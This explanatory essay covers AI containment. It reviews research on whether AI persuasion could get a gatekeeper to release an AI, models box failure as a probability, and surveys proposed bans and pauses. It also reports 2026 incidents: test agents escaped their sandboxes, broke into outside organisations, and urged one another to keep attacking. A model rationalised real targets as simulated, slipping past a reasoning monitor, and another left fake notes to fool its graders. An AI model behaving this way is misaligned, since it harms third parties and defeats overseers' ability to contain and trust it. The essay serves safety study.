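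When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. When they did not learn the right answers, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, no less often than the one that had always been right. People started out trusting the AI and lost that trust only when they saw evidence against it. They also trusted AI advisers more than human ones, following the AI's advice 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent of the time, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped a person.

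Gatekeepers who can check an AI's answers within minutes are like the participants who received feedback. Those who ask it about drugs or economic policy may wait years to learn whether it was right, and a patient AI could give honest answers to every question they can check. Jones and colleagues also found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking resisted best. This is some evidence against the worry that thoughtful people make poor gatekeepers because they take arguments too seriously.

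However, five conversations in one sitting may not show how much an AI would influence people over months of contact. Jones and colleagues point out that short studies could underestimate an AI's influence if people become attached to it or come to rely on it, or overestimate it if people gradually learn when not to trust it.

Most of the AI's persuasive effect faded over ten months, which suggests that a gatekeeper who agreed to release an AI might later change their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions immediately and then not again for at least five months, so their results do not show whether waiting a day or a week before releasing the AI would help. A delay would not help much if the AI could talk to the gatekeeper again during that time.

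### Is there a ceiling?

Some people think a superintelligence would persuade gatekeepers little better than a skilled human does, because the listener sets the limit. A person can take in only so many arguments, has interests and habits that words hardly change, and can always stop thinking about the question. The differences among human persuaders are evidence for this view. A randomly chosen member of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and debaters with an average of nearly nine years of competitive experience moved them by 8.3. Coaching added about one more point, which could have been chance. If the whole range of human skill spans fewer than four points in a hundred, a persuader far above that range might gain only a few more. The tie at human speed and length also supports this view, since it suggests that the AI's lead came from how much it could write rather than from a better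 understanding of its listeners.

The opposing view is that humans have weaknesses that no human persuader has found. These studies measure what particular persuaders achieved, not the most that a listener could be made to believe. General-purpose models have already outperformed the best human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues could recruit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that larger models persuade better and that training a model to persuade can make it substantially more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues, summarising that work, say that size was not the main factor. Listeners in the debate study also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense of having been lied to was 0.05.

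Some writers reach the same conclusion without assuming any unknown weakness. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) describes running a program received from extraterrestrials in a box on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. It argues that the AI would still be released eventually, because the people who examine it have feelings and take them home after work. Such appeals rarely free human prisoners, but the example shows that a limit on AI persuasion would not make gatekeepers safe if it were above the level needed to open the box. The role-plays suggest that the limit is above that level for some gatekeepers, because human players seem to have reached it already.

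Researchers could test the two views by giving successive models the same persuasion task, with the same limits on speed and length. If the listener determines how much persuasion is possible, newer models should level off near the best humans even as they improve at everything else. Their persuasiveness should keep rising or suddenly jump if listeners have weaknesses that haven't been found yet. Without the length limit, a rise could just mean that newer models write more.

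An even more informative study would examine who gives in. Researchers could select people committed to refusing one specified act, train them, reward them well for holding out, and have both expert human persuaders and AI systems try to change their minds for weeks. If the listener sets the ceiling on persuasion, those who withstand the experts should mostly withstand the AI as well. That prediction would fail if AI systems regularly persuaded people whom no expert could. The researchers would have to count individual failures rather than average opinions, and they would need many participants. If 1,000 committed people each had one conversation with the AI and all refused, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the 95 percent confidence level.

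If a participant in such a test gave in, that would be stronger evidence than if they refused, because a later, more capable model might persuade people who refused this one. The specified act would also have to be harmless, since researchers cannot ethically cause real harm in an experiment, as Akbulut and colleagues note of their own studies. Participants would know or guess this, so they would have less reason to refuse, as in the role-plays.

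## Sandbox escapes and the people on watch, 2025 to 2026

A gatekeeper who refuses to release an AI may still not stop it from escaping by another route. In 2025, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argued that people could make such routes hard to use, even for a superintelligence. In 2026, AI systems being tested at several companies reached outside computers, though nobody had agreed to release them.

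### Limits on any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that an AI far above the human level would still face limits from computation, information theory and physics, contrary to the common assumption that it would be all but omnipotent. They propose building safeguards on these limits, the way engineers already protect systems from human attackers. Engineers start from primitives, basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, then combine them into protocols and add practices that keep the protocols usable. They also write down a threat model, an exact statement of what the attacker can do.

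The threat model is the most useful of these for the argument about boxes, because it states what the attacker can do. Engineers can study whether an attacker with those abilities could defeat a particular barrier, but nobody can say whether "a superintelligence" could get out.

In the researchers' example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As the researchers grant AIvan more abilities, up to inventing new physics, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt codes that resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Suppose the message is a single letter, numbered from 0 to 25, and Alice adds a random number from 0 to 25 to it, starting again from 0 after 25. Whatever her letter was, all 26 results are equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing about the letter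 from the result, however intelligent it is. This holds only if the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused, and people have to ensure all three.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat the people on watch as a "side channel", a way around the protocol. They argue that an AI can't count on persuading anyone and risks detection if it tries. Keepers can also require several people to agree before anything happens, or split a secret so that no one person holds all of it. If an AI could persuade any one keeper with probability *q*, and the keepers decided independently, its chance of persuading all *k* would be *q*ᵏ. At *q* = 0.5, five keepers reduce the risk to about 3 percent. But five would be no safer than one if they always made the same decision. Keepers with the same training may fall for the same argument, and one who has given in can help persuade the others.

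Critics reply that human attackers have already defeated many such safeguards. Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reached computers with no internet connection, and encryption fails once somebody gives away the key. They add that people would have to retest every safeguard as AI improved, which could take more years than they have. They also doubt that anyone could protect all the weapons, water supplies and vehicles that an escaped AI might attack.

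Stuxnet shows that physical separation can fail, but not how often it fails when people maintain it carefully. A better objection is that the proof behind the one-time pad covers only the message, and nobody has a comparable proof for a room full of computers and staff. The researchers promise only that layered defences would slow the AI down, make it work harder and make it easier to catch, so people would have longer to respond. This makes it important to catch the AI early. In a companion paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also partly agrees with the critics about time, since it calls for developing the necessary tools long before a crisis.

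### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into software. The models work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps, and each agent has a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents in its July 2026 tests were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. They could install software from a service on OpenAI's network, and that service had a limited internet connection.

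The agents found flaws in the service that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker knew about, and used the service to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Both the software and the set-up were at fault, because the flaws mattered only while the service linked the agents to the internet.

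People had at least three earlier chances to act. In late May, during training runs, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to agents in a test, and the staff on call advised against stopping it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded and crashed the service, responders took it offline and removed the access the agents had gained. The leaders of that response did not understand that the agents had been working together. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

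OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's staff had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies shared what they knew. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff began stopping the tests only after a further alert on 19 July, about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. They connected the two events on 20 July, 55 days after agents first got online.

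OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it, which the staff on call in June did not do.

The company now requires these monitors for all training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools. It also promised better isolation and clearer rules about who may stop a run. People who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training may have encouraged the behaviour,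 because agents had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings.

In September outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reported that they had discovered another episode, in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had seen some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

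### Doors that people left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been looking for a hidden piece of information in what they were told was a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected to the internet. The error was in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the earliest incident dated from April.

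The first search missed some records. In August, while preparing material for outside investigators, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which nobody had noticed for about seven months. Anthropic's reassessment in September describes a much wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

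Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside systems. When researchers replayed parts of the episode and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped during its incident once it realised its target was real, but it usually kept going when researchers replayed that episode.

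Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and promised to check every route to the internet before a test begins, according to *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026). The company has since added monitors that can block an action as it happens and set conditions for outside partners. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating independently.

Meta's case also began with a set-up error. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* reports that a misconfigured test let one of the company's agents access another organisation's systems, and that Meta has since added safeguards. Less information is available about Google's case. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes only that Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into "gently savaging some websites".

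The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access without explicitly telling them how they were allowed to use it. In those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions that the testers had not authorized. OpenAI reports that the institute considers the lack of instructions a possible contributing cause.

### Two and a half hours

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got online again, through a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements the company had made to the sandbox's defences after July proved insufficient. The agent sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

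This time the monitoring worked, raising an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the training run, which was expected to stop automatically, kept going, and staff took about two and a half hours from the alert to stop it by hand, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). If this was one of the most severe alerts, they took five times as long as the rule from August allowed. OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models and decided never to resume training this one.

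The two and a half hours did little harm in this case, but Vinge's imaginary prisoner, which thinks a million times faster than its masters, could have done about 285 years' worth of human thinking in that time.

The delay is also relevant to the power switch that Turing considered in 1951. Since the Hugging Face attack, American lawmakers have proposed compulsory "kill switches" for advanced AI. Experts doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. In September, OpenAI controlled the run and its staff knew about the problem within minutes, but stopping it still took hours.

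| Case | Kind of fault | When people noticed | When it stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Unknown software flaws, plus a network link | Parts of it in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, January | Set-up | August | Before anyone noticed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April | Set-up | Late July | Before anyone noticed | Anthropic |
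| Meta | Set-up | – | – | IBTimes UK |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Gap in the sandbox's filter | After about 12 minutes | About 2.5 hours after the alert | Stan |

Another OpenAI case became public in November. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal model tried to reach the internet after its permitted connection failed.

### A failure the role-play does not test

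None of the companies' accounts describes an AI persuading a staff member to let it out. In the closest case in OpenAI's account, one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another objected that this would manipulate a real person.

In the AI-box experiment, the gatekeeper has to read what the AI writes and knows that it is trying to get out. Some staff at OpenAI had seen agents get online without permission, but the company did not yet understand what this meant for containment. More importantly, a gatekeeper in the game can keep the AI contained by doing nothing, whereas OpenAI's agents were already getting out, so staff had to act to contain them.

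This changes what makes a good keeper. Someone who stubbornly refuses every argument might still ignore an alert, or hesitate to interrupt an expensive test that is probably going well. If only one alert in 100 is genuine, staff who stop the work every time will stop it 99 times for nothing, and may soon learn to let it run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes stopping the default, so staff need a reason to carry on. Requiring several people to approve a release, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest, doesn't help here, because the agents never asked for approval.

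A company could test its staff's attention more easily than their resistance to persuasion. It could stage harmless escapes without warning and measure how long people take to notice them and then to stop them. The September run was in effect such a test, and it showed that people can take much longer to stop an escape than to notice it.

People also cannot read everything. In Anthropic's wider search, a first automated scan picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million records for closer review. A person reading one a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need more than 50 years to finish, so Anthropic had Claude read them. If AI systems do most of the watching, they become part of the gatekeeper, and the question of whether a gatekeeper can be persuaded applies to them too.

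Monitors can be misled. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, on the records of its incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation in which no real harm was occurring. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Kovacs also reports that a second OpenAI model left fake notes to try to trick the AI systems that graded its work.

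OpenAI's agents influenced one another too. One paused because it recognised that it should not attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, so we can learn little from this about how often an AI guard would give in. But an organisation that replaces a persuadable person with an AI would need to test the AI's resistance to persuasion as carefully as the person's.

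### Differences from the debated box

The systems in these cases were very good at breaking into computers, but they were not superintelligent and made clumsy mistakes. OpenAI's agents got in one another's way. Many already had the correct answer to their test but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the automatic grader required more. A superintelligence should be harder to contain than these agents, though people who knew they were guarding one would presumably build a stronger box and watch it more closely.

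The companies had also lowered some safeguards on purpose, to test what the models could do. In later tests of the same kind, OpenAI found that the instructions and software ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings by more than a hundredfold. Transformer, a publication about AI, still called the July attack a textbook case of loss of control. It pointed out that models run without these safeguards inside AI companies, and that the AI Security Institute had found ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. This reply is fair because a new model spends its first months inside the company, before the public safeguards apply.

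A strict box would also have lacked the tools and network links. In *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, observed that OpenAI's sandbox was not completely cut off. She suggested that companies might have to send engineers to a data centre to plug in directly. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that such tests belong on computers with no internet connection. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

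OpenAI allowed the link because many tasks require an agent to install software. Cutting it would make the agents safer but less useful, the same choice that Brown's imaginary corporation faced in 1998. Even an agent without a link can affect the outside through its work. Miner describes weaknesses that a security company found in four AI coding tools, where the agent stayed in its sandbox but trusted software outside ran something the agent had written. Vinge's prisoner gets free in much the same way, except that his masters read his advice before acting on it.

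The people running these tests had told the models to attack computers. The models were trying to finish the task and showed no sign of seeking freedom for its own sake. This makes the cases less like prison breaks, but they still fit the argument about instrumental goals. Redwood Research, which investigated the July attack with METR, found that most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given an impossible task by mistake. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might help the group.

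### Hinton, Ng and Green

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks the incidents show a trend. At a conference in Las Vegas in August, he said that people would not keep control of AI systems by "just outthinking them so they can't escape", because the systems are getting smarter. He wants designers to make AI systems care more about people than about themselves.

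His phrase fits OpenAI's July case best, because the agents there found weaknesses that the people in charge had missed. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, people had left a way out by mistake, so the models did not need to outthink anyone to get online. Those cases are evidence that capable models now turn human mistakes into attacks on other organisations.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, disagreed with Hinton on the same stage. He argued that repeated predictions of catastrophe could discourage open research and competition, and accused the people making them of changing their story to stop others from releasing free software. Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs, asked for "science, not science fiction". Ng's complaint is about the motives and effects of such warnings, so it could be right even if the boxes are weak. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher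 at Georgetown, gave a more direct reason to play down the July attack. He told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its tests. If so, more care should fix the problem. The September escape is evidence against this because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks on improvements, though it did not involve a break-in at another company.

Security specialists disagree less about ordinary sandboxes. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a tester's conclusion that a standard virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills because it has too many features to attack. This conclusion does not rule out simpler, purpose-built sandboxes.

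Green describes himself as mostly a referee of other people's arguments, but he is severe about OpenAI's staff. He writes that they did nothing about the messages in May and applied only a "band-aid" in July. His main worry about sandboxing is that separately boxed agents can still influence one another. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store, and that these changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers. If personal assistants can pass on instructions through email and shared documents in the same way, isolating each one will not be enough, because the messages they need for their work can carry harmful instructions. People who keep several AIs in separate boxes would therefore have to guard whatever the boxes share as carefully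 as the exits.

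## How long the box must hold

The sandbox escapes of 2026 lasted hours or weeks. Keeping a superintelligence boxed for as long as we like means the box must hold for years, through thousands of conversations, so even a daily risk of escape that seems negligible can add up to a likely escape. Nobody has measured that daily risk, so the calculations below use illustrative figures to show which inputs matter most.

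### Small risks, many conversations

If the box has the same chance *p* of failing in every conversation, whether the gatekeeper releases the AI or the AI escapes, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it holds through *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the box has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 conversations and about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000. Having 10,000 conversations takes 27 years at one a day and less than three years at ten a day.

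For a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,000 conversations, *p* has to be about one in a million. No test with human subjects could show that *p* is that low. If 1,000 committed people were tested and all refused, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, and a box with that rate has only a 5 percent chance of lasting 1,000 conversations. To show by the same method that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about three million refusals in a row.

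Keepers can more easily reduce the number of conversations. If they consult the AI only 100 times, they can have the same 99 percent chance of no failures with a failure rate of one in 10,000 per conversation. This makes the AI less useful, as does every other restriction on the channel.

### Can the risk shrink fast enough?

If the risk of release in each conversation, *p*, stays constant and above zero, the chance that the box holds falls towards zero as the conversations go on, so no box of this kind is permanent. But the risk need not stay constant, because keepers may learn from experience and their employer may improve their training.

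Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the box fails in conversation *i*, given that it has held until then. The chance that it survives the first *n* conversations is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If every *p*ᵢ is below 1, the chance that the box holds forever is above zero only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite.

For one half of the proof, 1 − *x* is never greater than *e*⁻ˣ, so the product is never greater than *e* raised to minus the sum of the chances. The product therefore goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. For the other half, suppose the sum is finite. From some conversation onwards, the remaining chances then add up to less than one half, so the box has a better than even chance of surviving all of those conversations. Only a limited number came before them, and the box had some chance of surviving each, so its chance of surviving every conversation is above zero.

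Two examples show how fast the risk has to fall for the box to have a chance of holding indefinitely. If the chance of failure in conversation *i* is 1/(*i* + 1)², or 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the box survives *n* conversations with probability (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 2). That is 75 percent after the first conversation, 55 percent after ten and never less than one half. If the chance of failure is instead 1/(*i* + 1), or 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the keepers still improve, but too slowly. The probability of survival is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is 9 percent after ten conversations, 0.1 percent after 1,000, and approaches zero as the conversations continue.

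Few gatekeepers need to keep an AI boxed forever, and over a limited period even a slow decline in risk helps a lot. Suppose the risk of failure in conversation *i* is 1/(*i* + 999), so that it starts at 0.1 percent and gradually falls. The box is still certain to fail eventually, but it has a 9 percent chance of lasting 10,000 conversations, compared with 0.005 percent if the risk had stayed at 0.1 percent.

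Improvement is not guaranteed, though. Keepers grow bored, retire and hand over to people with less experience, and the AI may learn from its failures or be replaced by a more capable successor. The only sure way to make the sum finite is to stop talking to the AI after a fixed number of conversations.

### Keepers who never give in

These calculations are unfair to people who believe in the gatekeeper, because they treat each conversation as an independent risk and so assume that everyone has some chance of giving in. Believers claim that some people have none. Suppose they are right about 30 percent of keepers, and that the other 70 percent each have a 1 percent chance of failing in any conversation. If an employer picks a keeper at random, the box holds through *n* conversations with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99ⁿ. That is 56 percent after 100 conversations and 30 percent after 1,000, and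 it never falls below 30 percent. Putting the average risk of 0.7 percent into the first formula would give about 0.1 percent after 1,000.

The same correction applies to uncertainty about persuasion in general. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that no speaker, however clever, can persuade a trained keeper should give the box at least a 30 percent chance of never failing by persuasion. The long-run case for the gatekeeper therefore depends mostly on whether persuasion has a limit, and much less on exactly how small the risk per conversation is.

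A long record is also evidence that a keeper is immovable. In this example, the chance rises from 30 percent to over 98 percent after the keeper has held out through 500 conversations. But the record is evidence only about that keeper with that AI, so the employer has to start again with a new AI or a new keeper. If the employer picks five keepers at random to guard the box in turn over 50 years, the chance that all five are immovable is 0.24 percent.

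A committee whose members must all agree to a release can be more likely to hold than a single gatekeeper, since one immovable member is enough to block it. If each member has a 30 percent chance of being immovable, five members picked independently have an 83 percent chance of including at least one who is. The chance stays at 30 percent if the five are so alike that either all of them are immovable or none is.

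Differences between members matter more than the number of members. Suppose that in each conversation the AI has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading any given member for reasons peculiar to that person, and a one in 100,000 chance of finding something that persuades everybody. With three members, the AI would persuade all of them for personal reasons only once in a billion conversations, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from something that would persuade everybody. Over 10,000 conversations, that risk adds up to about a 10 percent chance of failure. Adding more members like these would not reduce it, but adding someone with a different profession, a different employer and no contact with the others might.

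### The next builder

Even a gatekeeper who never fails guards only one AI. If one group can build a superintelligence, others are probably close behind, and some of them will release theirs because they decide that it is trustworthy or that they can't wait. The world will then contain an unboxed superintelligence, however long the first gatekeeper keeps refusing.

The gaps between AI developers are currently short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The motive to release a boxed superintelligence is also strong. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who heads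 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says he thinks anyone who could steer a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else, which might well appeal to states.

A careful builder may even make its competitors move faster. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to reach superintelligence first, to set a good example, pushes other companies to race as well. A laboratory that announced a boxed superintelligence would push them much harder, because it would have proved that superintelligence can be built.

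If the rivals do box their AIs, the danger is smaller but still there. Ten boxes that each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year create about the same yearly risk as one box with a 10 percent chance.

A better reply is that an AI outside a box need not cause a disaster. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In their tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold, and failed containment is one of them. The other five are that an AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself, that somebody builds an AI that can start doing so, that people fail to make its goals safe, that the AI does not make them safe itself, and that nothing deters it from doing harm. A rival whose AI has safe goals may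 release it without harm, so the argument should count only rivals whose AIs are dangerous.

Barrett and Baum also consider having one AI stop others from gaining a decisive advantage. It would have to be able and motivated to do so, and the first AI to take the lead would need to have been designed for this purpose. An AI can hardly do this from inside a box, so its keepers would have to release it or act on its instructions.

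### Three rates

The question for keepers who are waiting for something safer is which of three events happens first. The alternative may arrive, the boxed AI may escape or talk its way out, or a rival's dangerous AI may appear outside any box. Let *a*, *e* and *r* be the yearly rates of these events, and suppose for now that the rates are constant. In any short period, the chance that something happens is proportional to *a* + *e* + *r*, and the alternative's share of that is *a*. The chance that the alternative comes first is therefore

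*a* / (*a* + *e* + *r*).

Suppose the alternative takes 30 years on average, so *a* is 1/30, and the box fails at a rate of 1 percent a year. Without rivals, the alternative has a 77 percent chance of coming first. If a rival's dangerous AI appears at a rate of 10 percent a year, that chance falls to 23 percent, and a perfect box raises it only to 25 percent.

| Box fails, per year | Rival's AI, per year | Chance that the alternative comes first |
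|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 77% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 10% | 23% |
| 0 | 10% | 25% |

On these inputs, the keepers would gain far more by halving the rate of rivals than by perfecting their own security. If the box is bad, perfecting security would help more. With one conversation a day, a 0.1 percent chance of failure per conversation amounts to a failure rate of about 37 percent a year. Even with no rivals, the alternative would then arrive before the box fails only 8 percent of the time. To keep the rate to 1 percent a year, the keepers need a failure chance of about one in 36,000 per conversation.

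All three inputs are guesses. Barrett and Baum declined to put numbers on their tree, which has many more branches, because so many of the values are highly uncertain. A rival rate of 10 percent a year may be much too low, since a company a few months behind the first could build a second superintelligence within the year. If a dangerous one appeared six months later on average, the alternative would have less than a 2 percent chance.

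Assuming constant rates also overstates the keepers' chances. It allows the alternative to arrive as early as next year, whereas research that has to pass through many stages may have almost no chance of finishing early. If the alternative arrives after exactly 30 years, the keepers' chance of lasting that long is *e* raised to the power −30 × (0.01 + 0.10), where *e* is now the mathematical constant. This is less than 4 percent, compared with 23 percent from the formula. Without rivals, the chance is 74 percent, close to the formula's 77, so ruling out an early arrival matters mostly when there are rivals.

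In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the choices of builders and governments determine the size of the risk from AI. He criticises people who picture building it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair warning against treating these rates as fixed. Most of the political proposals of 2025 and 2026 are in effect attempts to lower *r*.

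### Bans, pauses and waiting periods

The strictest proposals would forbid superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be made safe. Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes bills with the same aim in the United States and Britain, and links them to fears that powerful systems are escaping human control.

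Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying a superintelligence, and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill defines superintelligence broadly, including systems that match human abilities across many kinds of task as well as those that far exceed them.

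This bill would ban developing a superintelligence, not only releasing one, so even a boxed one would be illegal. The agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. If everyone obeyed, there would be no superintelligence to guard, which is a more complete solution than any gatekeeper can offer. But a law in one country doesn't bind builders in another, so the bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls.

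Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Other leaders at the UN called for a slower pace and more coordination. Anthony Aguirre welcomed those calls in *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, but said that the urgency requires practical solutions.

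British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked Andy Burnham's government to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in November's midterm elections, together with public worry about AI, made American safety legislation more likely. Late that month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban, saying that neither could wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

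An October working paper by more than two dozen researchers describes a longer pause with a fixed end. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. The pause would last perhaps ten years. A company short of suitable chips couldn't quietly break the pause as it could a promise, and a few firms dominate much of the chip supply chain. The obvious difficulty is that data centres already have chips that can train models. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow AI by regulation, let alone by redesigning its hardware.

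The companies themselves propose much shorter delays. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing progress, but not halting it, so that safety work could keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not get there first. On 30 November he asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their most capable new models to build the next ones, except in safety work. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own models.

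On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but gave no number of days. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* points out that nobody has agreed how to measure the gap between AI and human capability, and that Anthropic's 14 days bind only Anthropic. Existing laws in the European Union, California and New York require large developers to publish or assess safety measures, but do not limit how quickly models may improve.

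The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a pause of each length would help. The estimate assumes that every builder in the world stops completely for the stated time, that *r* then returns to 10 percent a year, and that work on the alternative continues throughout. These assumptions are more generous than the real proposals, most of which would only slow some builders.

| Proposal | Length | Standing | Chance that the alternative comes first | Source |
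|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 23.3% | – |
| Anthropic's delay | At least 6 weeks | One company, voluntary | 23.5% | Business Standard |
| Legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days for each model | Proposed to Congress in November 2026 | 23.8% for one wait of 90 days | The Business Times |
| Open letter of March 2023 | At least 6 months | Laboratories did not adopt it | 24.4% | Nautilus |
| Inference-only chips | About 10 years | Working paper | 42% | Nautilus |
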